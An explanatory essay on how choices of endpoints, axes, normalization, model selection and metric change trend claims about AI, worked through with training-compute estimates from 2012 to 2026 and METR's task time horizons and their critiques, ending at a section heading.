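# How start dates, axes, normalization and metrics change claims about AI capability and safety trends

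## How a trend claim is built, and what can change it

A trend claim is a statement that some measure of artificial intelligence (AI) has changed at a certain rate over a certain period. Familiar examples are that the computing power behind the largest models doubles every few months, or that chatbots have become harder to trick into giving dangerous advice. Forecasters, governments and AI companies rely on such statements because nobody can observe "AI progress" directly. They can observe a list of models, each with a release date and some number. To calculate a rate from that list, an analyst has to make several choices that the data don't determine.

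A trend claim depends mostly on four decisions. The analyst first picks a metric, which is the quantity to plot, and then the endpoints, which are the first and last dates (or models) to compare. The analyst also chooses a linear or logarithmic axis and may normalize the values, which means dividing them by or adjusting them for something else, such as cost or the number of attempts. Any of these decisions can change the answer even when every number is correct.

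### One series, several trends

Suppose a company releases one model a year, measures each model's capability on a scale where 2 is twice as good as 1, and records its spending. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Year | Capability | Spending | Capability per unit of spending | Doublings since year 0 | Reaches a pass mark of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
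| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 5 | no |
| 5 | 128 | 64 | 2 | 7 | yes |

The usual way to express fast growth is a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. For a value y₁ at time t₁ and a value y₂ at time t₂, it is

T = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln(y₂ / y₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From year 0 to year 3 capability goes from 1 to 8, so T = 3 × 0.693 / 2.079 = 1 year, or 12 months. From year 0 to year 5 it goes from 1 to 128, and T = 5 × 0.693 / 4.852 = 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. From year 3 to year 5 it goes from 8 to 128, and T comes out at 6 months.

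All three figures are correct, but the definition of doubling time assumes steady growth, and the formula gives a doubling time for any two values whether or not growth between them was steady. Here capability doubled every 12 months up to year 3 and every 6 months afterwards, so 8.6 months was not the doubling time in any year. An analyst who suspects a change of pace can let the trend line change slope at some date, called a breakpoint, but then has to choose the date or a rule for finding it.

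On a linear axis, the series is nearly flat for the first three years, and the last year alone accounts for 96 of the 127 points of growth. On a log axis, where equal distances mean equal ratios, the last year accounts for two of the seven doublings, and the series is a straight line that becomes twice as steep at year 3. A steep final year on the linear chart doesn't show that the percentage growth rate rose, because a series that doubled every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) would also get more than half its growth, 16 points of 31, in the final year. A change in the percentage rate appears as a bend on the log axis. The linear axis is still better for some purposes. If each extra unit of capability is worth as much to its users as the last, they gained most of the benefit in year 5, and the linear chart shows that gain directly.

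Dividing by spending changes the trend more drastically. Capability per unit of spending rises from 1 to 2 in the first year and then stays at 2. Someone who wants to know whether the company's methods have improved needs a measure like this. The column doesn't help with judging whether the best model can now do something dangerous, because a model that has a dangerous capability has it regardless of how much it cost.

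But dividing capability by budget assumes that doubling the budget should double capability. If capability normally grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the performance, the right divisor is the square root of the budget. The same records then show an eightfold rise in efficiency between year 1 and year 5, instead of no improvement. The two results differ only in how much capability the analyst expects a given budget to buy.

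The last choice is the metric. Suppose the only published result is whether the model reaches a score of 100. The record then shows five fails followed by a pass, which looks like four years without progress and then a sudden leap. The metric also limits the other choices. A change from zero (fail) to one (pass) has no doubling time, and a score with a maximum, such as percent correct, cannot keep doubling however much the models improve.

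### The measures in use

On real measures, a score of 2 is not clearly twice as good as a score of 1. Four of these measures come up often in arguments about AI trends.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

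The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, can use it to compare models released too far apart to be compared on any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method. The scale's zero point is set by convention, like that of degrees Celsius, so progress is measured in points per year and a doubling time for ECI would be meaningless.

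Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a yardstick for the whole industry and released OpenAI's own figures. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

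Attack success rate, a safety metric, is the share of attempts to make a model break its safety rules that a grader counts as successful. It depends on the attacks and the grader as well as the model. If the attacker gets ten tries at each request instead of one, and any success counts, the rate will usually go up even if the model hasn't changed.

### Fitting a line, and choosing what to fit

A doubling time from two values throws away everything in between. Most analysts therefore take the logarithm of every value and fit a straight line by least squares, which means finding the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between line and points as small as possible. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the value and t the year, the slope is

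b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where the bars mark averages. The slope b is in doublings per year, so the doubling time in months is 12 / b. For the invented series the logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, the slope is 24 / 17.5 = 1.37, and the doubling time is 8.75 months.

The line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithms (an R² of 0.97) but misses the change of pace at year 3. When a quantity has risen a great deal, a high R² is weak evidence of constant growth, because almost any rising line will capture most of the rise. The gaps between the points and the line are more informative. Here the points lie above the line at both ends and below it at years 2 and 3, which is the pattern an upward bend produces.

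End values matter so much because, in this formula, each point affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date, here year 2.5. Halving the value for year 3 moves the doubling time from 8.75 to 8.9 months, while halving the value for year 5 moves it to 9.8 and leaving out year 5 moves it to 10. With six points, one late model can shift the result by more than a month, and analysts usually know least about the latest model. With hundreds of points spread over the period, a single value matters much less.

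A trend also depends on which models are included in the fit. A common practice is to include only record-setters, models that beat everything released before them. If the invented example had a second company, with cheaper models that scored 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 2, none of them would set a record, so the fit to record-setters would still give a doubling time of 8.75 months. A fit to all twelve models would give about 13 months. The fit to record-setters describes the frontier, the best available at each date, while the fit to all models describes something closer to a typical release. Both are legitimate subjects, but an author who writes "AI capability doubles every 8.75 months" has chosen the frontier without telling the reader.

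Selection changes a trend's slope when the selection rule works differently at different dates, for instance because obscure papers from last year are easier to find than those from 1975. If an analyst instead adds weaker models evenly across the whole period, the line moves down but its steepness stays the same. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about obscure papers missing from its data.

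Uneven numbers of releases can have a similar effect. Ordinary least squares weights each model equally, so a year with ten releases counts for more than a year with two, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways: record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records. Epoch AI also checks whether leaving out any single observation changes which curve fits best, so its analysis is checked more thoroughly than most published trends.

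### Training compute, 2012 to 2026

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good example of how these choices affect trend claims based on real data. It has a natural unit and a true zero, and researchers usually plot it on a log axis. The main remaining disagreements are about which endpoints to use and which models to include, and these are enough to produce different trend claims.

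OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that taught itself to play Go. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. A threefold error at one end hardly matters over so large a rise, because it would only move the doubling time to somewhere between 3.1 and 3.7 months. Over a single year in which compute actually grew tenfold, the same error could give a doubling time anywhere from 2.4 to 6.9 months.

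Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 onwards and estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. Other analysts used different time windows and got different estimates.

| Analysis | Window | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 large, well-known systems | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | all 31 milestone systems | 3.7 months |
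| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | all 93 milestone systems | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept 2015 to 2022 | 16 "large-scale" systems | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | June 2017 to May 2024 | ten largest language models at each date | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI | mid-2020 to May 2024 | ten largest language models at each date | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI | 2020 to Nov 2026 | five largest language models at each date | 5.2 months |

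In the second row, Sevilla and colleagues cut their own data to OpenAI's period and nearly reproduced OpenAI's result with twice as many systems, so the longer window is enough to explain the gap. Their 95% interval for the short window runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the later estimate of 5.7 months. An interval like that would have warned readers in 2018 that the estimate could change this much, but OpenAI's headline gave only a single number.

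In the longer series, the doubling time was 3.7 months in the first part of the decade and 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, yet 5.7 months over the whole decade, slower than in either part. This is because the two fitted lines do not meet. The earlier one ends near 10²¹ operations and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, about twenty times lower. Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. A single trend may have slowed, or a separate class of very expensive projects may have split off in late 2015, in which case OpenAI's fit mixed the two classes. They favour the split, partly because a drastic change in funding would explain it. On that reading, ordinary systems kept much the same pace throughout, with doubling times of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 after. The split remains a judgment, because they first sorted the systems by eye and only afterwards chose a numerical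 threshold to match. When they varied the threshold, the doubling time for large-scale systems from 2016 to 2022 moved only between 10.3 and 11.6 months.

Two programs from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, cause much of the confusion because they used far more compute than anything before them. An outlier that large makes the trend line steeper if it falls at the end of the period studied, as AlphaGo Zero does in OpenAI's analysis, and flatter if the period starts in 2016 or 2017. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 without the pair and 3.3 times a year with them. Early outliers also affect trends fitted only to record-setting models, because they stop later models from counting as records. When Sevilla and colleagues removed the pair, the number of record-setters from 2016 to 2022 rose from seven to nine. Their table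 gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the pair and 7.5 months without, though their text gives about a year with the pair included. They advise against fitting trends to record-setters where a few outliers can dominate.

Data from just after OpenAI's window led to the opposite conclusion. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months between those two models, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much. Lyzhov was right that the forecast had failed, but starting a comparison at AlphaGo Zero has the same weakness as ending one there.

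As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The start date matters here too. A fit to the ten largest language models from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of about tenfold a year. Epoch AI explains that language models began small and were catching up with the rest of the field until about 2020, which is a good reason to start the fit in 2020, though the choice does need a reason.

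Other choices make little difference. When Epoch AI varied its definition of the frontier from the five to the twenty largest models at each date, its estimate of growth from 2010 to 2024 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. In a separate breakdown of what drives the growth, it got very similar results whether it started in 2017, 2018 or 2019. Using a small sample makes a bigger difference. A fit to only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave a growth rate of 10.9 times a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 63.

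Such choices can change a forecast substantially. Based on growth rates available in June 2020, compute had grown 3.2 times a year since 2010 for all notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest at each date. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, the slower rate predicts that the largest model in December 2023 would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the faster rate predicts nearly 3 × 10²⁶, about fifteen times as much. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have predicted about 2 × 10²⁷.

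## The case that capability has grown at a steady exponential rate

Compute is an input to a model, so a rise in compute doesn't prove an equal rise in ability. The best-known evidence that ability itself has grown exponentially comes from METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. If that rate continued and also held for ordinary software work, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

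The argument rests more on the slope of the trend line than on any one model's horizon. In a January note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors called the slope and the forecast drawn from it the most important numbers to estimate. The author also said they had no idea whether the "true" horizon of one leading model was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The case therefore depends on whether the slope can be estimated reliably from uncertain horizons for individual models.

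### From passes and fails to a horizon

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Longer ones included fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and rewriting a financial testing tool to run much faster on graphics chips (8 hours). METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then tested thirteen models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks.

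In the first stage of the analysis, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t / h)^β equal to 1/4, which gives

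80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, METR originally gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is 5.48 times the second, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 = 0.81. The curve then predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

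A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The second stage is the least-squares fit described earlier, which METR applies to the logarithms of frontier models' 50% horizons.

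*How to game the METR plot* argues that this procedure produces a straight line on a log axis almost automatically. The paper recovers the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, not its results on individual tasks, and assuming the same fixed slope for every model. The trend appears because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of task length and models' raw scores on them have risen at a fairly steady rate. The logistic curve is not responsible, since other curves also give an exponential trend.

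If METR's tasks were spread evenly across the nearly 17 doublings in human time from one second to 30 hours, each doubling of a model's horizon would add about six percentage points to its score. The seven-month trend would then be equivalent to a score that rises by about ten points a year. The steady rise is a finding, because the method did not guarantee it. The exponential form comes from METR's decision to measure difficulty in ratios of human time.

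### The record since 2019

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new suite of 228 tasks, for which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53. METR reran 14 models, and the time horizons of some changed considerably.

| Model | Horizon on the 170-task suite | Horizon on the 228-task suite (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
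| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | +11% |

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, or about six and a half months, on both the old suite (95% interval of 162 to 223 days) and the new one.

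The agreement is partly a result of METR reusing its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in a hybrid series instead of rerunning those models. They are the earliest points on the chart, so they strongly influence the slope. Where METR had new estimates throughout, the revision did change the slope. It lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

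The next models brought the suite close to its limit. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26. The 12-hour figure therefore depends on a few tasks of uncertain length, and very little data constrains the curve beyond that point.

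In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about values above 16 hours. Its list of models without a time horizon grew to include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of evaluations. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment.

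Whether growth so far has been exactly exponential is harder to establish. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to data from the newer suite. All four match the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. A constant doubling time therefore summarizes the record well, but the record is not enough to show that the underlying growth is exponential.

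### Why a wrong horizon can still give the right slope

METR's main defence of the exponential trend is that a constant error in its measurements would not change the growth rate. Suppose every measured horizon is c times the true horizon h, perhaps because the people METR timed were slower than typical professionals. Since log(c × h) = log c + log h, the error moves the whole line on a log plot up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their forecast holds even if the measurements are off by a factor of 10. If all the horizons were ten times too long, month-long tasks would arrive 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or about 23 months at seven months per doubling.

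The defence fails if the error grows with capability. If the measured horizon is proportional to the true horizon raised to a power k, the measured slope on a log axis is k times the true slope, so the true doubling time is k times the measured one. For example, if k is 1.1, a measured doubling time of 7 months corresponds to a true doubling time of 7.7 months.

Over the full record, estimated horizons range from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even for k to reach 1.1 over that range, METR would have to have made a large error, overstating the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor about two and a half times that for GPT-2. As with OpenAI's compute estimates, the long span of the data makes the slope less sensitive to such errors.

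### What METR's own checks changed

METR published a test of its modelling assumptions in March 2026, after a mistake was found in its software. The software used regularization, a common technique, to penalize large values of β, which made every fitted curve too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the error grew with capability. The error was small, and fixing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

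METR then varied its other choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on their 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve for success against task length | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | within 5 to 10% for most, down 40% for Opus 4.6 | down for most |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10 to 15% | little change |
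| Correction for noise in task lengths | down about 30% (plausibly 0 to 60%) | up about 20% (plausibly 0 to 50%) |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

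A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and models might have seen those tasks in training. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about three-quarters of a doubling, or five months of progress if time horizons double every seven months. Most of it came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Opus 4.5. On one problem, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the small number of tasks.

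Noise in the task lengths is more worrying for the slope. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks recorded as longest will be there partly because their lengths were overestimated, and the best models' horizons depend on those tasks. METR simulated the effect and found that it did not substantially distort 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but probably inflated them afterwards.

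Nearly all these changes lower the newest 50% horizons, and several leave older models almost untouched, so the defence that a constant factor doesn't alter the growth rate does not apply. They have little effect on the long-run trend because they are small relative to the total rise. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which combines private tasks, a noise correction and an alternative curve, is 5 hours 9 minutes. This reduces the rise since GPT-2 from 14.4 doublings to 13.2 and makes the average doubling time about 9% longer. The same correction has a larger effect on the rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from a year before Opus 4.6 with a horizon of one hour. It reduces that rise from 3.6 doublings to 2.4 and makes the doubling time about 50% longer.

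Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but had a similar doubling time. Both horizons come from one two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement of the trend. METR acknowledges that, as a result, better performance on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. When METR tested how well each version of its analysis predicted results on unseen tasks, a logistic curve with the same β for every model did best. With a common β, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must have the same doubling time.

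The level of the 80% horizon is very uncertain too. METR's checks on curve shape and noise suggest that its published values are too low, while *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they are about ten times too high, by a similar factor for every model. This uncertainty makes it harder to decide which work to hand over to AI, since some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

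### Reanalyses by outsiders

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may come from one or two attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through both stages of the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

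METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average task times because, it says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes them longer than three hours. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%.

ErnestScribbler also names a possible bias that only METR has the data to check. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. This error would grow with capability, so horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

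In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian let difficulty vary freely with human time instead of assuming it was linear in the logarithm of that time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

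The flat stretch covers about four of the fourteen doublings since GPT-2. Models that improved at a constant rate would pass through it quickly, which would look like a temporary speed-up on METR's chart. Growth over the whole period could still average out to a straight line, but a change of pace within the period does not necessarily mean that AI development changed pace.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

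The objections so far concern how METR analyses its data. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, criticises the data, arguing that the tasks are unlike real work and that the human times do not represent the people who do that work.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on software fixes from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

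METR again replies that such gaps affect the level of the trend. If a factor of 5 to 18 applied equally to tasks of all lengths, it would delay the forecast by 16 to 29 months and leave the slope unchanged. That is doubtful, because knowing a project probably saves a larger share of the time on a week of work than on a ten-minute fix.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the gap in performance between more and less "messy" tasks widens over time. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves. This is useful but limited evidence against a plateau. The experiments could detect only large differences in trend, and a computer could score even the messier tasks.

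METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at very different levels. For visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The Transformer article replied that these datasets share the original's faults: many of the task times are guesses, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train heavily for such benchmarks. If so, agreement between domains adds little evidence of a steady trend, because the same errors could produce the same slope in all of them. METR partly agrees about training, saying that companies can turn anything a computer can grade into a training exercise, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities.

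Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google derived from their own staff's use of AI with METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on September 1, 2026, Naam's METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes based on OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes based on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

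A constant 33-fold gap would be an error in level of about five doublings. A widening gap would mean that METR's slope does not apply to real work, which is the most serious challenge to the steady-growth case. The evidence for widening is still thin. It covers four months at one company, and the METR-style figures are converted from ECI scores because METR's suite could not measure models this strong. The tasks also differ in that METR made sure people could complete each one in its original suite, while some requests from a company's staff may be impossible to complete.

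The November update moves METR's testing closer to real research. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Measuring against human reliability

A fixed 50% success threshold applies the same standard to a six-second task and a six-hour task, although people are much less reliable on the longer one. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would match human reliability at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

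The gap between 1.9 and 6.8 follows from the geometry. The new horizon is the point where the human and AI curves cross. If both are logistic curves, with slopes β_H for humans and β_A for the model, and the slopes stay fixed while the model's 50% horizon h grows, then

crossing point ∝ h^(β_A / (β_A − β_H))

Suppose the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's. The exponent is then about 3.6, each doubling of h multiplies the crossing point by about 12, and a doubling time of 6.8 months falls to 1.9 months. As the two slopes approach each other, the exponent grows without limit, so the measure is extremely sensitive to β, the parameter that METR's data determine least well.

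*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how extreme these estimates can get, since the figure in its title is about 840,000 years. The measure's creator agreed that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human results used for comparison and that METR needs better ones, but noted that using stronger human results moves the date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

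This measure needs data on failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths. In the 2025 data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST, the suite that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. If many of the failures had little to do with the task, as METR believes, the human curve understates what professionals can do, and models overtake it too early. The underlying argument does not depend on that curve. If human reliability falls as tasks get longer, progress towards human level can be faster than growth in a fixed 50% horizon suggests, and the seven-month doubling time does not measure that progress.

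## The case that progress has sped up since 2024

The seven-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to the frontier models METR has measured, going back to 2019. The later the line starts, the steeper it is. METR gave doubling times for three starting dates when it changed its task suite in January 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170-task suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, 228-task suite (95% interval) | Growth per year on the 228-task suite |
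|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A doubling time of D days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/D) a year, so the choice of starting year changes next year's forecast almost fivefold. People who think AI progress has sped up see the slope of these figures roughly double around 2024.

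The table alone is weak evidence for a speed-up. On the older suite, the intervals for 2019 and 2023 overlap widely, and much of the apparent speed-up since 2023 appeared when the new tasks were introduced. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that difference alone would change the slope. METR gives no interval for the 2024 window, which contains the fewest models.

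Starting at the beginning of 2024 also makes progress look faster, because that date comes just after a lull. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. From the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, horizons doubled every 151 days on average. The doubling time drops to 116 days if the count starts with the November version, and to 93 days if it starts with GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024. If some of the growth in 2024 made up for the lull, a fair estimate of the pace should include both the lull and the growth that followed.

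A single jump can also look like a faster trend. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 10 points at once when a new method arrives, and then keeps rising by 10 points a year. Over the two years around the jump it gains 30 points, or 15 a year, although the yearly trend never changed. An analyst who extends the 15-point line will overestimate every later model. To forecast well, the analyst has to know whether the slope changed, the level changed, or both did.

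### Why a bend is easy to find

Allowing a trend to change slope never makes the fit worse, because the lines before and after the change can always have the same slope. Choosing the date of the change after seeing the data improves the fit further, because the analyst can pick whichever date best fits the random errors.

Eight invented models, released six months apart, score 102, 104, 110, 113, 119, 126, 129 and 137. The scores were made by adding errors of up to 2 points in either direction to a steady rise of 5 points per release. A single straight line fitted to them has a slope of 5.05 points per release and a sum of squared errors of 15.9. The best fit with two separate lines splits the data after the fourth model, giving slopes of 3.9 and 5.7 and a sum of squared errors of 7.0. An analyst could report that progress had sped up by 46%, and that two lines had less than half the squared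 error of one, even though the underlying rate was constant.

Statisticians often correct for this with a penalty for complexity. One common version is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. In the example, the two lines need three extra parameters (a level, a slope and the date of the cut). These raise BIC by 3 × ln 8 = 6.2, but the better fit lowers it by 8 × ln(15.9 / 7.0) = 6.6. The two-line model therefore has a slightly better BIC, even though the underlying trend has no bend.

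Later data give a harder test of whether the bend is real. Four releases on, the steady trend reaches 155, as the single line predicts, while the steeper of the two lines predicts 159. The two-line model will predict later releases better than the single line if the bend is real, but usually worse if the bend came from random errors.

### Epoch AI's test on later data

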